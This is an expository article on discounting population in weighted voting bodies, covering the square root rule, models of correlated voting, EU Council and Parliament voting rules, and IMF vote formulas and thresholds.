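The explanation is that voters' opinions shift together across a state or a country. In 2000, California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. If it had behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would have been about six times more predictable than Vermont's, but it was hardly more predictable. To test this explanation, Gelman and colleagues took the presidential vote in each congressional district, removed the national swing, and grouped the districts at random into imaginary states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 expected if voters were independent. The square root rule would therefore suit an electorate without national, regional or state swings.

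These swings also undermine the step that multiplies the two probabilities. Utah's electoral votes can decide the election only when the national result is close. Utah votes heavily Republican in such years, so a voter there is very unlikely to be decisive at both levels.

An exponent of −0.1 implies that a citizen's chance of deciding the result is inversely proportional to N^0.9, where N is the size of the electorate. Equal influence then requires a country's power to be proportional to N^0.9, so a country with a hundred times the population of another gets 63 times the power, instead of ten times under the square root rule. Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend this formula and regard proportional weights as close enough and easier to explain.

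The data come from contests between parties or candidates, while a council votes on proposals that citizens seldom vote on directly. Opinions on a single proposal could follow a different pattern, but there is little reason to expect citizens to form them more independently, because news, party loyalty and national interest also shape opinion on treaties and regulations.

Defenders of the rule reply, as they do for the power indices, that a constitution should not depend on how people happen to vote. Dennis Leech adds that every combination of votes deserves equal consideration because every voter has the right to choose. Gelman and colleagues answer that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. For example, it can make neighbours more likely to agree than strangers. They accept that weights should ignore passing political patterns,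 such as Utah's distance from the national median, but not a pattern that appears in every electoral system they examined. This answer is convincing because founders can know that a country will usually lean one way or the other without knowing which way.

### When correlation restores proportional weights

In *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, Kirsch and Langner (2012) work out the best weights when citizens influence one another. They aim instead to keep the council's result as close as possible to that of a popular vote, and call the difference between the two the democracy deficit. No set of weights can remove this deficit for every proposal, so they minimise the average of its square.

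If opinion in each country is independent of opinion in the others, the best weight for a delegate is the expected margin of the vote at home, counted in votes. A delegate speaks for the majority and against the minority, so the two sides partly cancel and the delegate represents only the difference. If citizens also form their opinions independently of one another, the expected margin is proportional to √N, which again gives the square root rule.

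Kirsch and Langner then suppose that each country has a prevailing opinion on each proposal, perhaps because of tradition or influential commentators. Citizens still vote separately, but the prevailing opinion makes all of them somewhat more likely to vote the same way. The expected margin and the best weight are then both proportional to N.

Even a slight lean can outweigh chance. Suppose that countries typically split 50.5 to 49.5. In a country of a million voters, this lean produces a margin of 10,000 votes, while chance alone would produce about 800. The lean has the larger effect in any electorate of more than about 6,400 voters, which would include those of nearly every state in the world.

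The same point holds for correlation in general. If c is the correlation between any two citizens' votes, the variance of the national margin is N + N(N − 1)c. The typical margin grows with √N when c is zero, but if c is positive and does not depend on N, the second term dominates in a large country and the margin grows with N. For the margin to keep growing with √N, c must shrink at least as fast as 1/N. This would happen if a country consisted of many small groups, such as families or villages, whose members voted together but independently of other groups, and larger countries had more groups rather than bigger ones.

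Citizens may also copy one another without any outside influence. Kirsch and Langner borrow a model of magnetism, the Curie–Weiss model, in which each voter prefers to agree with the rest. The result depends on the strength of that preference:

- below a critical strength, the best weights are proportional to √N;
- exactly at the critical strength, they are proportional to N^(3/4);
- above it, they are proportional to N.

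Below the critical strength, imitation widens margins by the same factor in countries of every size, so the square root rule still holds if imitation is equally strong everywhere. If its strength varies, more conformist countries should have more weight than others of the same size. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025) develops a way to estimate such interactions from voting data. Few states would accept a treaty that set weights this way, because it would reward countries for being uniform.

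In the last case Kirsch and Langner consider, people in different countries share a prevailing opinion. All the delegates then nearly always vote the same way, so any division of the weights does about equally well. This result is of little use to a body whose members disagree.

### Other aims and the curves they recommend

Equal influence and a small democracy deficit are only two of the aims founders might choose. The table shows the curve that suits each aim, where N means proportional to population. The choice of aim matters little if citizens are independent, but a good deal if people in the same country share opinions or interests.

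| Aim | Independent citizens | Citizens who share opinions or interests |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every citizen to change a decision | √N | N |
| Council results close to the popular vote | √N | N |
| Greatest total welfare | √N | N |
| Equal welfare for all citizens | √N | Equal votes |
| Greatest total welfare, with diminishing returns to winning | Not modelled | Between equal votes and N |
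| Same chance for every citizen to set a policy on a scale | √N | N |

Equal influence and closeness to the popular vote lead to the same curve but apply it to different things. Equal influence sets how much power each delegate should have, and founders can achieve it at many quotas by adjusting the weights. The democracy deficit, which measures distance from the popular vote, depends on both the weights and the quota. Machover uses a related measure, the average size of the majority that a council decision overrides, and shows that it never falls as the quota rises. A quota close to one half therefore suits founders who care most about majority rule. However, Kirsch and Langner find that if citizens share opinions, the deficit per voter does not disappear in large populations, even with the best weights.

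#### Total welfare

Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, ask which voting rule gives the people of a union the greatest total benefit. If countries' interests are independent of one another, that rule is a weighted vote with a threshold. Each country's weight reflects the total its people stand to gain or lose when its delegate votes yes or no.

Correlation between citizens' interests matters here too. If the interests of a country's citizens are unrelated, most of their gains and losses from a proposal cancel out, and the remainder grows with the square root of the population. If they all gain or lose together, nothing cancels and the total grows in proportion to the population. In *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules for boards of representatives*, Beisbart and Bovens (2007) find that square root weights do best for both total welfare and equality of welfare when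 interests are unrelated. When interests within each country are identical, total welfare requires proportional weights, while equality requires giving every country the same vote. Each citizen then gets their way exactly as often as their country does, so citizens of different countries do equally well only if their countries do.

These results assume that interests in different countries are unrelated. Beisbart and Hartmann (2010), in *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules under interstate utility dependencies*, relaxed this assumption in simulations of the EU Council. The ranking of the rules mostly stayed the same, with exceptions when some states' interests were partly opposed. In theory, the best rule may then have no fixed weights, because the weight a state should have depends on which other states vote with it.

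#### Diminishing returns to winning

In these welfare calculations, a citizen who is usually on the winning side gains as much from another win as one who usually loses. *Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues, 2012) assumes instead that each further win is worth less than the last. Total welfare is then highest when small countries win more often than they would under proportional weights.

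An example with two countries shows the effect. Suppose one has 60 per cent of the other's population, everyone within a country agrees, and the two countries disagree on half of all proposals. Under majority rule the larger country wins every dispute, so its citizens get their way on all proposals, while the smaller country's citizens get their way on half. If each citizen's welfare rises with the logarithm of their success rate, total welfare is greatest when the smaller country wins one in eight of the disputes. If the smaller country had less than half the larger country's population, total welfare would be greatest when it won none of them.

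Koriyama and colleagues prove that when there are many countries, the best rule is a simple majority of weighted votes. Each country's weight is its population multiplied by how much its citizens value a little more success. Citizens of large countries win more often, so more success is worth less to them, and weights rise more slowly than population. Weights are proportional to population if extra success is worth the same however often citizens already win, and equal if only the worst-off citizens count.

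This argument justifies discounting without assuming that citizens are independent, but the discount is usually mild. Koriyama and colleagues use their method to divide 751 votes among the 27 EU members of the time. Proportional weights would give Germany about 126 votes and Malta 0.6. The method gives them about 109 and 0.8 with logarithmic returns, and 97 and 0.9 with more steeply diminishing returns. Square root weights would give them about 71 and 5.

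Most of this discount falls on the largest members. Under logarithmic returns, Germans get their way in 71 per cent of decisions, Belgians in 53 per cent and Maltese in 50 per cent. Because the small countries have nearly the same success rate, their weights relative to one another stay nearly proportional to population. The argument therefore gives little support for granting microstates extra votes.

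The size of the discount also depends on how quickly returns diminish, which Koriyama and colleagues assume rather than measure. Their argument relies on opinion in different countries being independent. If several countries always agree, the method treats them as one large country, and their individual weights may no longer follow a discounted curve.

#### Policies on a scale

Penrose considered only yes-or-no votes, but governments often bargain over amounts, such as a tax rate or an emissions limit. Maaser and Napel therefore simulated choices on a scale from 0 to 1. Each delegate adopts the position of their country's median voter, who has half the country on either side. The council decides by simple majority and adopts the position of the decisive delegate, whose votes complete a majority when votes are added up in order from one end of the scale. Each citizen should have the same chance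 of being the median voter in the decisive delegate's country.

In a country of N people, each has a 1/N chance of being the median voter, so giving citizens of different countries equal influence requires a delegate's chance of being decisive to be proportional to N. If citizens' preferences are independent, the medians of large countries lie closer to the centre of the scale, where the decisive delegate usually is. Delegates from large countries would therefore be decisive more often even if all delegates had equal weight, and weights close to √N are enough to make a delegate's chance of being decisive roughly proportional to N.

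Maaser and Napel tested power rules with exponents from 0 to 1, running 10 million simulated decisions for each rule. With 15 or more countries of widely varying size, the best exponent was between 0.48 and 0.5. With ten countries the results were inconclusive, with best exponents ranging from 0 to 0.6. The square root also did worse when countries had similar populations, or when there were one or two very large countries and many small ones, unless there were around a hundred members. In simulations of the 25-member EU Council and the US Electoral College, 0.5 was the best exponent they tried. A quota well above one half removes the advantage of being near the centre, so large countries need more weight than the square root gives them.

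Maaser and Napel conclude that the square root rule is more robust than critics had thought. It holds for graded policies as well as yes-or-no votes, but it still depends on citizens' preferences being independent. If those preferences are spread evenly over the scale, the median of a country of 1 million people typically lies within about 0.0005 of the centre, and that of a country of 100 million within about 0.00005. The simulated countries therefore prefer almost the same policy, and large countries' advantage comes from these tiny differences. If national positions differ substantially, a large country's median is no more likely to be central than a small one's, and weights must be roughly proportional to population to give citizens equal influence. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reports that later research on this kind of model also found that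 realistic polarisation between countries restores proportional weights.

### Governments that do not follow their citizens

The remaining premise is that delegates vote with their national majority. Few governments consult their citizens before voting in an international body, and some do not hold free elections.

Suppose a government sides with its citizens' majority three times out of four, regardless of the size of that majority. It votes yes 75 per cent of the time when the majority favours a proposal and 25 per cent of the time when the majority opposes it. Changing the majority's position therefore changes the probability of a yes vote by 50 percentage points instead of 100, so each citizen has half the influence that a faithful delegate would provide. If all governments are equally responsive, everyone's influence falls by the same factor and the recommended curve stays the same.

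If governments differ in how closely they follow their citizens' opinions, the two aims conflict. Equal influence would require giving the unresponsive government twice the voting power, to make up for the influence its citizens lose at home, but keeping the council close to the popular vote would require giving it less weight. In Kirsch and Langner's calculation, the best weight for the second aim is the expected popular margin in favour of the delegate's position, with the margin counted as negative when the delegate votes against the majority of citizens. The government in the example would get half the weight of one that always follows its citizens' majority. If a government's votes had no connection with its citizens' opinions, its best weight would be zero, and no amount of voting power would give its citizens influence.

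The welfare argument can hold even if governments don't follow public opinion. Beisbart and Hartmann assume that a delegate votes yes when the people of the state gain on average, whether or not most of them favour the proposal. They note that Barberà and Jackson assume no specific strategy. A government might support a quarantine rule that protects its citizens even though most of them oppose it, and its vote would still be good evidence of what benefits them. If the government served only a ruling family or an industry, its votes would be a poor guide to its citizens' interests.

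A treaty could hardly adjust weights for how responsive each government is to its people, because states would first have to agree on which governments represent their people. If founders assume that all governments serve their people about equally well, and that people in the same country share many interests, the welfare argument supports weights between proportional ones and the mildly discounted ones that Koriyama and colleagues recommend. Founders who prefer square root weights for governments need a different justification, such as that both large and small states are willing to accept them.

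## Discounted population in the European Union

Sweden proposed square root weights for the Council in 2000 and Poland did so in 2007, but a majority of EU governments rejected them both times (Kurth, *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union*, 2007). The Council has discounted population in other ways since 1958, making it the longest-running practical test of the idea.

### Negotiated weights up to the Treaty of Nice

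Until 2014 each member had a fixed number of votes, which governments renegotiated whenever the Union enlarged. These renegotiations preserved parity among the largest members. In 1951 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, told the French official Jean Monnet that he could not "conceive of the Community without total parity". Germany and France still had equal votes half a century later, although German reunification had added about 16 million people.

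Governments set the last of these weights in the Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001. In a Union of 27, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy had 29 votes each, Spain and Poland 27, Romania 14, Hungary 12 and Malta 3. The weights followed the square root of population only very roughly, and the steps between states were irregular. Spain had 45 per cent fewer people than Germany but only 7 per cent fewer votes, while Romania had 52 per cent fewer people than Spain and 48 per cent fewer votes.

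A proposal needed 255 of the 345 votes, or 73.9 per cent, and the support of a majority of states. If a member asked for a check, the states in favour also had to contain 62 per cent of the Union's population. Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Invariably Suboptimal*, note that states with 255 votes between them almost always met the other two conditions.

The high threshold allowed only 2 per cent of the possible combinations of 27 members to pass a proposal, compared with 7.8 per cent in the earlier Council of 15. Felsenthal and Machover (2007), in *Analysis of QM Rule adopted by the Council of the European Union*, considered the 2 per cent figure dangerously low. Because governments bargain before they vote, they expected long, hard bargaining rather than the rejection of 98 per cent of proposals.

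### The double majority

In 2003 a convention drafting a European constitution proposed to abolish the negotiated weights and count states and people separately. Half the states, with 60 per cent of the population, would be enough to pass a decision. Spain and Poland stood to lose most, and this dispute was the main reason a Brussels summit failed that December. In June 2004 governments raised the thresholds to 55 per cent of states and 65 per cent of population. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005, but the Lisbon Treaty kept its voting rule, which took effect in November 2014.

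The Union has 27 members, so a proposal now needs 15 states to vote for it. An abstention counts as a vote against, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* page. If the proposal does not come from the Commission or the Union's foreign policy chief, it needs 72 per cent of states, or 20.

The Council's qualified majority rule discounts population by requiring a proposal to win two counts together, one with an equal vote for every state and one with votes in proportion to population. Governments don't have to negotiate weights, because the Council updates its population figures every January. Agence Europe's *Updating of EU Member States' population figures for calculating qualified majority voting* (2024) gives the Union's population for 2025 as 451 million, which made the population threshold 293 million. Germany had 18.49 per cent of the total population.

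A blocking minority must include at least four states, so a proposal opposed by only three passes even if they contain more than 35 per cent of the population. On 2006 figures, Felsenthal and Machover found ten groups of three that the clause prevents from blocking. By 2022, after the United Kingdom had left, there were 21, according to *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023). These are a negligible fraction of the at least 67 million combinations that can block, so the clause hardly affects any power index. Its political effect is probably larger, because without it Germany and France, which together have about 34 per cent of the population, could block with a single partner as small as Denmark.

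### Who gained and who lost

The table uses Felsenthal and Machover's calculations for the 27 members in 2007, including the United Kingdom. The first three columns of results give each state's share of power on the Penrose–Banzhaf index. The last three give its blocking power, the percentage of passing combinations that it could defeat by changing its vote to no.

| Member | Share of population | Power: Nice | Power: Lisbon | Power: square root | Blocking: Nice | Blocking: Lisbon | Blocking: square root |
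|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 16.7% | 7.8% | 11.6% | 9.4% | 81% | 78% | 62% |
| Poland | 7.7% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 77% | 38% | 42% |
| Hungary | 2.0% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 38% | 18% | 22% |
| Malta | 0.08% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 10% | 11% | 4% |

Under the Lisbon Treaty, Germany's share of power rose by half and Malta's by two-thirds. Hungary lost a quarter of its share, the largest proportional loss of any member, and Poland lost 23 per cent. The four largest and six smallest members gained, Denmark and Slovakia barely changed, and the other fifteen lost.

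Medium-sized states lost voting power because the population count mainly helps large states and the count of states mainly helps small ones. Życzkowski and Słomczyński compare the rule to a heavy, flexible beam lifted by its two ends, which always sags in the middle, though pulling harder at either end changes its shape. Penrose had warned in 1952 that two counts of this kind would favour large countries.

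Changing the thresholds does not solve the problem. Kirsch and Langner found that the pair of thresholds that brought power closest to the square root rule was 17 states with 77.5 per cent of the population. Even with these thresholds, one member's share of power was more than double what the rule would give it, and only 2.2 per cent of combinations of states could pass a proposal.

Shares of power don't show that the Lisbon Treaty made decisions much easier to pass. Almost 13 per cent of combinations of members can pass a proposal, so every member is decisive more often than it was under the Nice Treaty. Poland's index tripled, from 0.031 to 0.098, but its blocking power halved. Malta was the only member to gain blocking power.

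The German statistical office's *New method of calculating a qualified majority* lists easier decisions and the principle of "one citizen - one vote" as the aims of the change. The Lisbon Treaty clearly achieved the first. Whether it achieved the second depends on the standard used. By the square root rule, Malta had 2.4 times its fair share of power in 2007, while Greece and Portugal had 17 per cent too little. Petróczy and Csató instead apply the proportional standard, which suits countries whose citizens share opinions. Using the Shapley–Shubik index, they find that 20 of today's 27 members have more than their share of power, though only a quarter of the Union's people live in them.

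Poland has grounds to complain under either standard. Its voting power was 11 per cent below its square root share in Felsenthal and Machover's figures, and it is 19 per cent below its population share in Petróczy and Csató's, the largest shortfall of any member.

### The Jagiellonian Compromise

In January 2004, a few weeks after the Brussels summit failed, Słomczyński and Życzkowski published an alternative in the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*. Both worked at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and had developed the plan with Marek Pieńkowski, a Dominican. In the title, they asked whether Nice was worth dying for, because "Nice or death" had become a slogan of Polish politicians who wanted to keep the Treaty of Nice's voting weights.

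Each state's weight would be the square root of its population, and a proposal would need 62 per cent of the total weight, the quota at which each state's voting power matches its weight. Polish journalists named the plan the Jagiellonian Compromise. It would have given Germany and Latvia more power than the Nice rules did, and Spain, Poland and most middle-sized states more than the double majority would. Życzkowski and Słomczyński acknowledged that Poland would lose considerable power compared with the Nice rules.

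In 2004, about 50 scientists endorsed the plan in an open letter to the member governments, "Scientists for a democratic Europe". The letter had no visible effect on that year's negotiations. The Polish government took up the plan in 2007, during negotiations on what became the Lisbon Treaty, and campaigned under the slogan "The square root or death". At the Brussels summit that June, the other leaders kept the double majority.

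Kirsch and Langner presume that the leaders did not want to rewrite the voting rules at such a late stage. Another possible reason is that square root weights would have given the four largest members and the seven smallest a smaller share of power than the double majority. A treaty change needs every member's consent, so any of these eleven governments could have vetoed the weights.

Poland had a veto over the treaty too, and it won concessions. Governments postponed the new rule until November 2014 to appease Poland, according to LSE's *The Lisbon Treaty's change to Council voting rules will have important implications* (2014). Until March 2017, any member could still demand a vote under the Nice rules. Governments also revived an older arrangement, the Ioannina compromise. According to CVCE, a research centre on European integration, it lets a group too small to block a proposal make the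 Council postpone the vote and keep looking for a solution. Since April 2017 the group has needed 55 per cent of the population, or of the number of states, required for a blocking minority. The population threshold is about 19 per cent of the Union's people.

The square root would have restored little of Poland's lost blocking power, raising it to 42 per cent from 38 per cent under the double majority, compared with 77 per cent under Nice. Germany's blocking power would have changed more, falling from 78 to 62 per cent. Poland was therefore campaigning more to narrow Germany's lead than to recover its own ability to block.

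The Hungarian think tank Századvég revived the plan in its *Proposal for reforming voting rules in the Council of the European Union* (2021), pointing out that the combined influence of Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia had fallen from 17 to 13 per cent. By Felsenthal and Machover's figures, square root weights would have raised it to about 15.5 per cent.

### Rounding and enlargement

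One criticism of the Jagiellonian Compromise is that it is sensitive to rounding. Square roots are rarely whole numbers, so a treaty would have to round them, and Kurth shows that rounding can change which coalitions win. In one of his examples, four countries have 45.05, 25.03, 20.03 and 9.89 per cent of the weight. The first and fourth together have 54.94 per cent, slightly less than the 54.95 per cent held by the second, third and fourth together. Rounding each weight to the nearest tenth of a per cent reverses the order and doubles the smallest achievable mismatch between weight and power. In another of his examples, rounding nearly halves the mismatch.

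For the 27-member Council, Kurth found that the exact best quota lay near 61.5 per cent, in an interval only about two billionths of the total weight wide. Small population changes move it, so keeping the mismatch at its minimum would require revising both the quota and the rounding every year. This matters little in practice because the mismatch is tiny and stays small over a wide range of quotas. Enlargement from 25 to 27 members moved the best quota only from 62 to 61.5 per cent. Rounding is a more serious problem in a body with few voters.

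If a proposal also needed the support of 15 states, the best quota for square root weights would rise to 68.3 per cent, and the proportion of combinations of states able to pass a proposal would fall from 16.4 to 5.7 per cent.

The existing double majority also has a rounding problem. Fifty-five per cent of 27 states is 14.85, which rounds up to 15, or 55.6 per cent of states. If the six Western Balkan candidates joined, 55 per cent of 33 would be 18.15, which rounds up to 19, or 57.6 per cent of states. This higher effective threshold would favour small states. They would gain in the same way if one member left the present Union, because the threshold would stay at 15.

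*The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* calculates how admitting the six candidates would change members' voting power. Enlargement would add 3.9 per cent to the Union's population but raise the number of states needed to pass a decision by four. The smallest existing members would therefore gain power despite having a smaller share of both the states and the population. Malta now has 1.74 per cent of the power, while Montenegro, with about as many people, would have 1.80 per cent in the larger Union. If the six founding members always voted together, their combined share of the power would fall from 38 to 25 per cent.

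If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia joined as well, every current member would have a smaller share than it has now. Germany's would fall from 12.2 to 10.1 per cent and Poland's from 6.2 to 4.9. Ukraine would rank fifth, with 5.4 per cent, based on an estimate of nearly 41 million people in 2022. The war makes that estimate uncertain, and when votes are based on population, such uncertainty affects them directly.

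Governments preparing for enlargement have considered new thresholds. In September 2023 a Franco-German working group proposed requiring 60 per cent of member states and 60 per cent of the population. Petróczy and Csató calculate that this would shift power strongly towards small states, because a proposal would need the support of 17 states, and would cut the proportion of combinations of states that can pass a proposal from 13.2 to 8.4 per cent. Lowering both thresholds works better. If a proposal needed 14 states and 61 per cent of the population, 20.8 per cent of combinations could pass it, and no member would lose more than 2 per cent of its present power.

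### Seats in the European Parliament

The Lisbon Treaty explicitly discounts population in allocating seats in the European Parliament. It gives each state between 6 and 96 seats and requires the distribution to be degressively proportional. Germany has 96 of the 720 seats filled in 2024, or one for about 870,000 people, while Malta has six, or one for fewer than 100,000.

Germany has 16 times as many seats as Malta in the European Parliament, with roughly 150 times the population. If seats were proportional to a power of population, this ratio would imply an exponent of about 0.55, close to the 0.5 of a square root. However, Penrose's argument for square-root weights does not justify this allocation, because members of the Parliament sit in party groups and vote individually, not through one national delegate.

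The treaty does not specify a formula, and governments still negotiate how many seats each state gets. Słomczyński and Życzkowski, in *Degressive proportionality in the European Union*, point out that many formulas would satisfy the treaty, and that using one would avoid disputes when populations or membership change. One of the simplest is the Cambridge Compromise, which gives every state five seats and distributes the rest in proportion to population, rounding up and capping each state at 96 seats.

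Germany's Federal Constitutional Court observed in its June 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty that a member of the European Parliament elected in Germany would represent about 857,000 citizens and one elected in Malta about 67,000. A majority in the Parliament might therefore represent a minority of citizens, and the court held that such a body could not represent a single European people on the basis of equal votes.

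The court nevertheless upheld the treaty. It accepted unequal representation because the Union was an association of sovereign states and had limited powers, while national parliaments, elected on equal votes, kept substantial powers. By this reasoning, the same allocation of seats would be unacceptable if the Union acquired the powers of a federal state.

### How often governments are outvoted

The Council adopts about 80 per cent of EU legislation under the double majority, but governments usually negotiate until few or none of them object. VoteWatch Europe, an organisation that tracked voting records, found that about 65 per cent of the Council's votes between 2009 and 2012 were unanimous.

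Individual states seldom lose votes. The political scientists Simon Hix and Sara Hagemann found that the United Kingdom was on the losing side in 2.6 per cent of votes from 2004 to 2009 and 12.3 per cent from 2009 to 2015, more than any other member in the later period. Germany and Austria came next, at 5.4 per cent. Germany had more voting power than any other member under the double majority and at least as much as any under Nice, so a high voting power index does not guarantee success. A government can still lose often if its preferences are unusual.

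Recorded votes understate the importance of the voting rule in the EU, as in other bodies that usually decide by consensus, but budgets offer another kind of evidence. Petróczy and Csató cite research from 2004 in which voting power could explain as much as 90 per cent of members' shares of EU spending, though later work suggests a smaller effect. Power and spending could also be correlated because both tend to rise with population.

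### Majority votes in 2025 and 2026

The most contentious recent use of the double majority was to keep about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets frozen in the EU. Member governments had frozen the assets under sanctions that required unanimous renewal every six months, so any one of them could have released the money. On 12 December 2025 the Council made the freeze indefinite under Article 122 of the EU's treaty, an economic emergency power that requires only a qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against. Either could have vetoed a renewal of the sanctions, but together they have about 3.4 per cent of the Union's people, which gave them almost no power to block a decision by qualified majority.

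A week later, EU leaders failed to agree on using the assets to back a loan to Ukraine. Belgium, where most of the money was held, feared that it would be liable if Russia sued. Belgium has 2.6 per cent of the EU's population and could not have blocked a qualified majority alone, but the other members did not override it when it had so much at stake. They chose to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead.

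Opposition to the trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur came closer to the population threshold. In January 2026 France, Poland, Austria, Hungary and Ireland voted against it and Belgium abstained. The six had about 31 per cent of the population, and blocking required more than 35 per cent. Italy, with 13 per cent, voted in favour after weeks of hesitation. It could have blocked the agreement by voting against it or abstaining.

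Enlargement still requires unanimity, and Hungary used its veto during 2025 to hold up Ukraine's accession talks. António Costa, the president of the European Council, suggested letting a qualified majority open each stage of the talks, while keeping unanimity for the final decision to admit a country. Hungary, which would have lost its veto over opening those stages, opposed the change.

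## Votes weighted by money or use

Votes weighted by what members pay in, or how much they use a service, can differ greatly from votes weighted by population. In the IMF, Luxembourg has 14,670 votes and Bangladesh has 12,118, although Bangladesh has about 250 times as many people. Such weights are not a form of population discounting, because a country with more people can have fewer votes. But the IMF and the satellite organisation Intelsat compressed the differences between members with the same devices that population formulas use, namely an exponent, a fixed base and a ceiling.

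### How the IMF sets its votes

The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. Each of its 191 members pays a subscription, its IMF quota, which also limits how much it can normally borrow. A formula helps to guide the size of these subscriptions:

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95.

Each variable is the member's share of the world total. IMF staff average GDP over three years, weighting values at market exchange rates at 60 per cent and values adjusted for price differences at 40 per cent. Openness is a five-year average of a country's current receipts from other countries and payments to them. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets. The staff then apply the exponent of 0.95, called the compression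 factor, and rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent.

The table applies the formula to two imaginary economies. The last row assumes that all members' compressed shares add up to 120 per cent before rescaling, about the total that the real distribution of IMF votes would give.

| Step | Large economy | Small economy |
|---|---|---|
| GDP (weight 0.50) | 20% | 0.010% |
| Openness (0.30) | 12% | 0.020% |
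| Variability (0.15) | 14% | 0.030% |
| Reserves (0.05) | 6% | 0.010% |
| Weighted average | 16% | 0.016% |
| After the exponent of 0.95 | 17.5% | 0.0248% |
| After rescaling | 14.6% | 0.0206% |

The large economy loses about 9 per cent of its share and the small one gains about 29 per cent, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to 1 to 708 to 1. IMF staff have also simulated exponents of 0.925 and 0.975, which would make the ratio 596 to 1 and 841 to 1 respectively. Even an exponent of 0.925 reduces the ratio far less than a square root would.

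The factor compresses economic size, not population, so the small economy's share would not change if its population doubled while the four variables stayed the same. India has more than a sixth of the world's people but 2.63 per cent of IMF votes, while the United Kingdom has less than a hundredth of the world's people and 4.03 per cent of the votes.

A member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights of its IMF quota. (Special drawing rights are a reserve asset whose value depends on five major currencies.) Each member also gets about 1,450 basic votes, because the IMF's founding agreement sets aside 5.502 per cent of all votes to be divided equally. Basic votes matter far more to the smallest members than the exponent does. Nauru has 1,480 votes, of which only about 30 come from its quota. The United States has a quota roughly 30,000 times as large as Nauru's but only about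 560 times as many votes.

*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* cites a 2006 analysis by Dennis and Robert Leech, which found that restoring basic votes to their original 1946 level would have given poorer countries better representation but still left the United States with more power than its share of the votes.

### The American veto and the constituencies

The United States holds 16.49 per cent of the votes in the IMF, so it can block changes to quotas and amendments to the founding agreement, both of which need 85 per cent. A reform that removed the American veto would therefore need American consent.

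The Penrose–Banzhaf index doesn't show how unusual this position is. A very high threshold makes members' power more equal, so with a threshold of 85 per cent the United States has only 2.90 per cent of the power, the same as Japan, China and Germany. But the United States can block a proposal alone, because the other members have only 83.5 per cent of the votes, while Japan cannot, because the others would still have 93.9 per cent.

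The Board of Governors, on which every member sits, leaves most decisions to an Executive Board of 25 directors. The largest members have a director each, and the rest form groups called constituencies, each of which elects one director. A director casts all of the group's votes and cannot split them, even if its members disagree. Canada, for example, shares a director with Ireland and ten Caribbean states. It has about two-thirds of the group's votes, so it can elect the director alone. That director also casts the other eleven states' votes, about 58,000 in total.

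A constituency can thus give a medium-sized member the influence of a large one. The Leeches criticised the system for giving too much influence to small European countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) extends Owen's treatment of alliances to an index that counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members. It applies this index to the IMF as of March 2025 and finds that alliances significantly change the distribution of power. However, like the Shapley–Shubik index, this index assumes that the winners divide a prize, which suits parties forming a government better than states deciding on rules for lending.

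### The threshold at which IMF power matches weight

In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, first posted in 2025, Dóra Gréta Petróczy asks which threshold would bring each member's power closest to its share of the votes. Petróczy calculated the Penrose–Banzhaf index of all 191 members of the Board of Governors at every threshold from 50 to 87 per cent, then compared their shares of power with their shares of the votes using several measures of distance. Some add up the gaps across all members, so large members dominate the result. Another uses the largest proportional gap for any single member, which protects small members too.

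| Threshold | US share of power | Japan | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 2.43% |
| 85% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.73% |
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 2.63% |

Members' voting power matched their voting weight best at a quota of 58 per cent on most measures and 59 per cent on one. At 58 per cent, the United States has 16.93 per cent of the power, close to its share of the votes. Japan has the largest gap between power and weight, at 2.72 per cent. The formula for the best quota with square root weights can also be applied to other weights. For the IMF it gives 60.91 per cent, close to the results of the full calculation.

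With a threshold of 50 per cent, the United States has too much power because it is so much larger than any other member. If everyone votes at random, the other members' yes votes average about 42 per cent of the total and usually fall between 35 and 49 per cent. The American vote is decisive when that figure is between 33.5 and 50 per cent, which happens about three-quarters of the time. With a threshold of 58 per cent, the range becomes 41.5 to 58 per cent, and the American vote is decisive only about half the time.

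A threshold of 58 per cent would make decisions harder to reach. About half of all combinations of members can pass a proposal by simple majority, but only 26.2 per cent could at a 58 per cent threshold, and 23.3 per cent at 59. Matching voting power more closely to vote share would not make the shares themselves fairer. Bangladesh, with about 2 per cent of the world's people, would have power matching its 0.24 per cent of the votes, whether or not that share is reasonable. The calculation also treats members as independent, so its results do not apply to the Executive Board, where constituencies vote as units.

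Luxembourg's power rose as its share of the votes fell in the EU's enlargements. Petróczy cites a 1980 analysis of the same paradox at the IMF, where an amendment to the founding agreement reduced the voting weight of 38 countries but increased their power.

### Slow reform at the IMF and the World Bank

Governments agreed on the IMF's last major realignment of votes in 2010, but it took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it. Economies have since grown at very different rates. Japan still has slightly more votes than China, whose economy is more than four times as large at market exchange rates.

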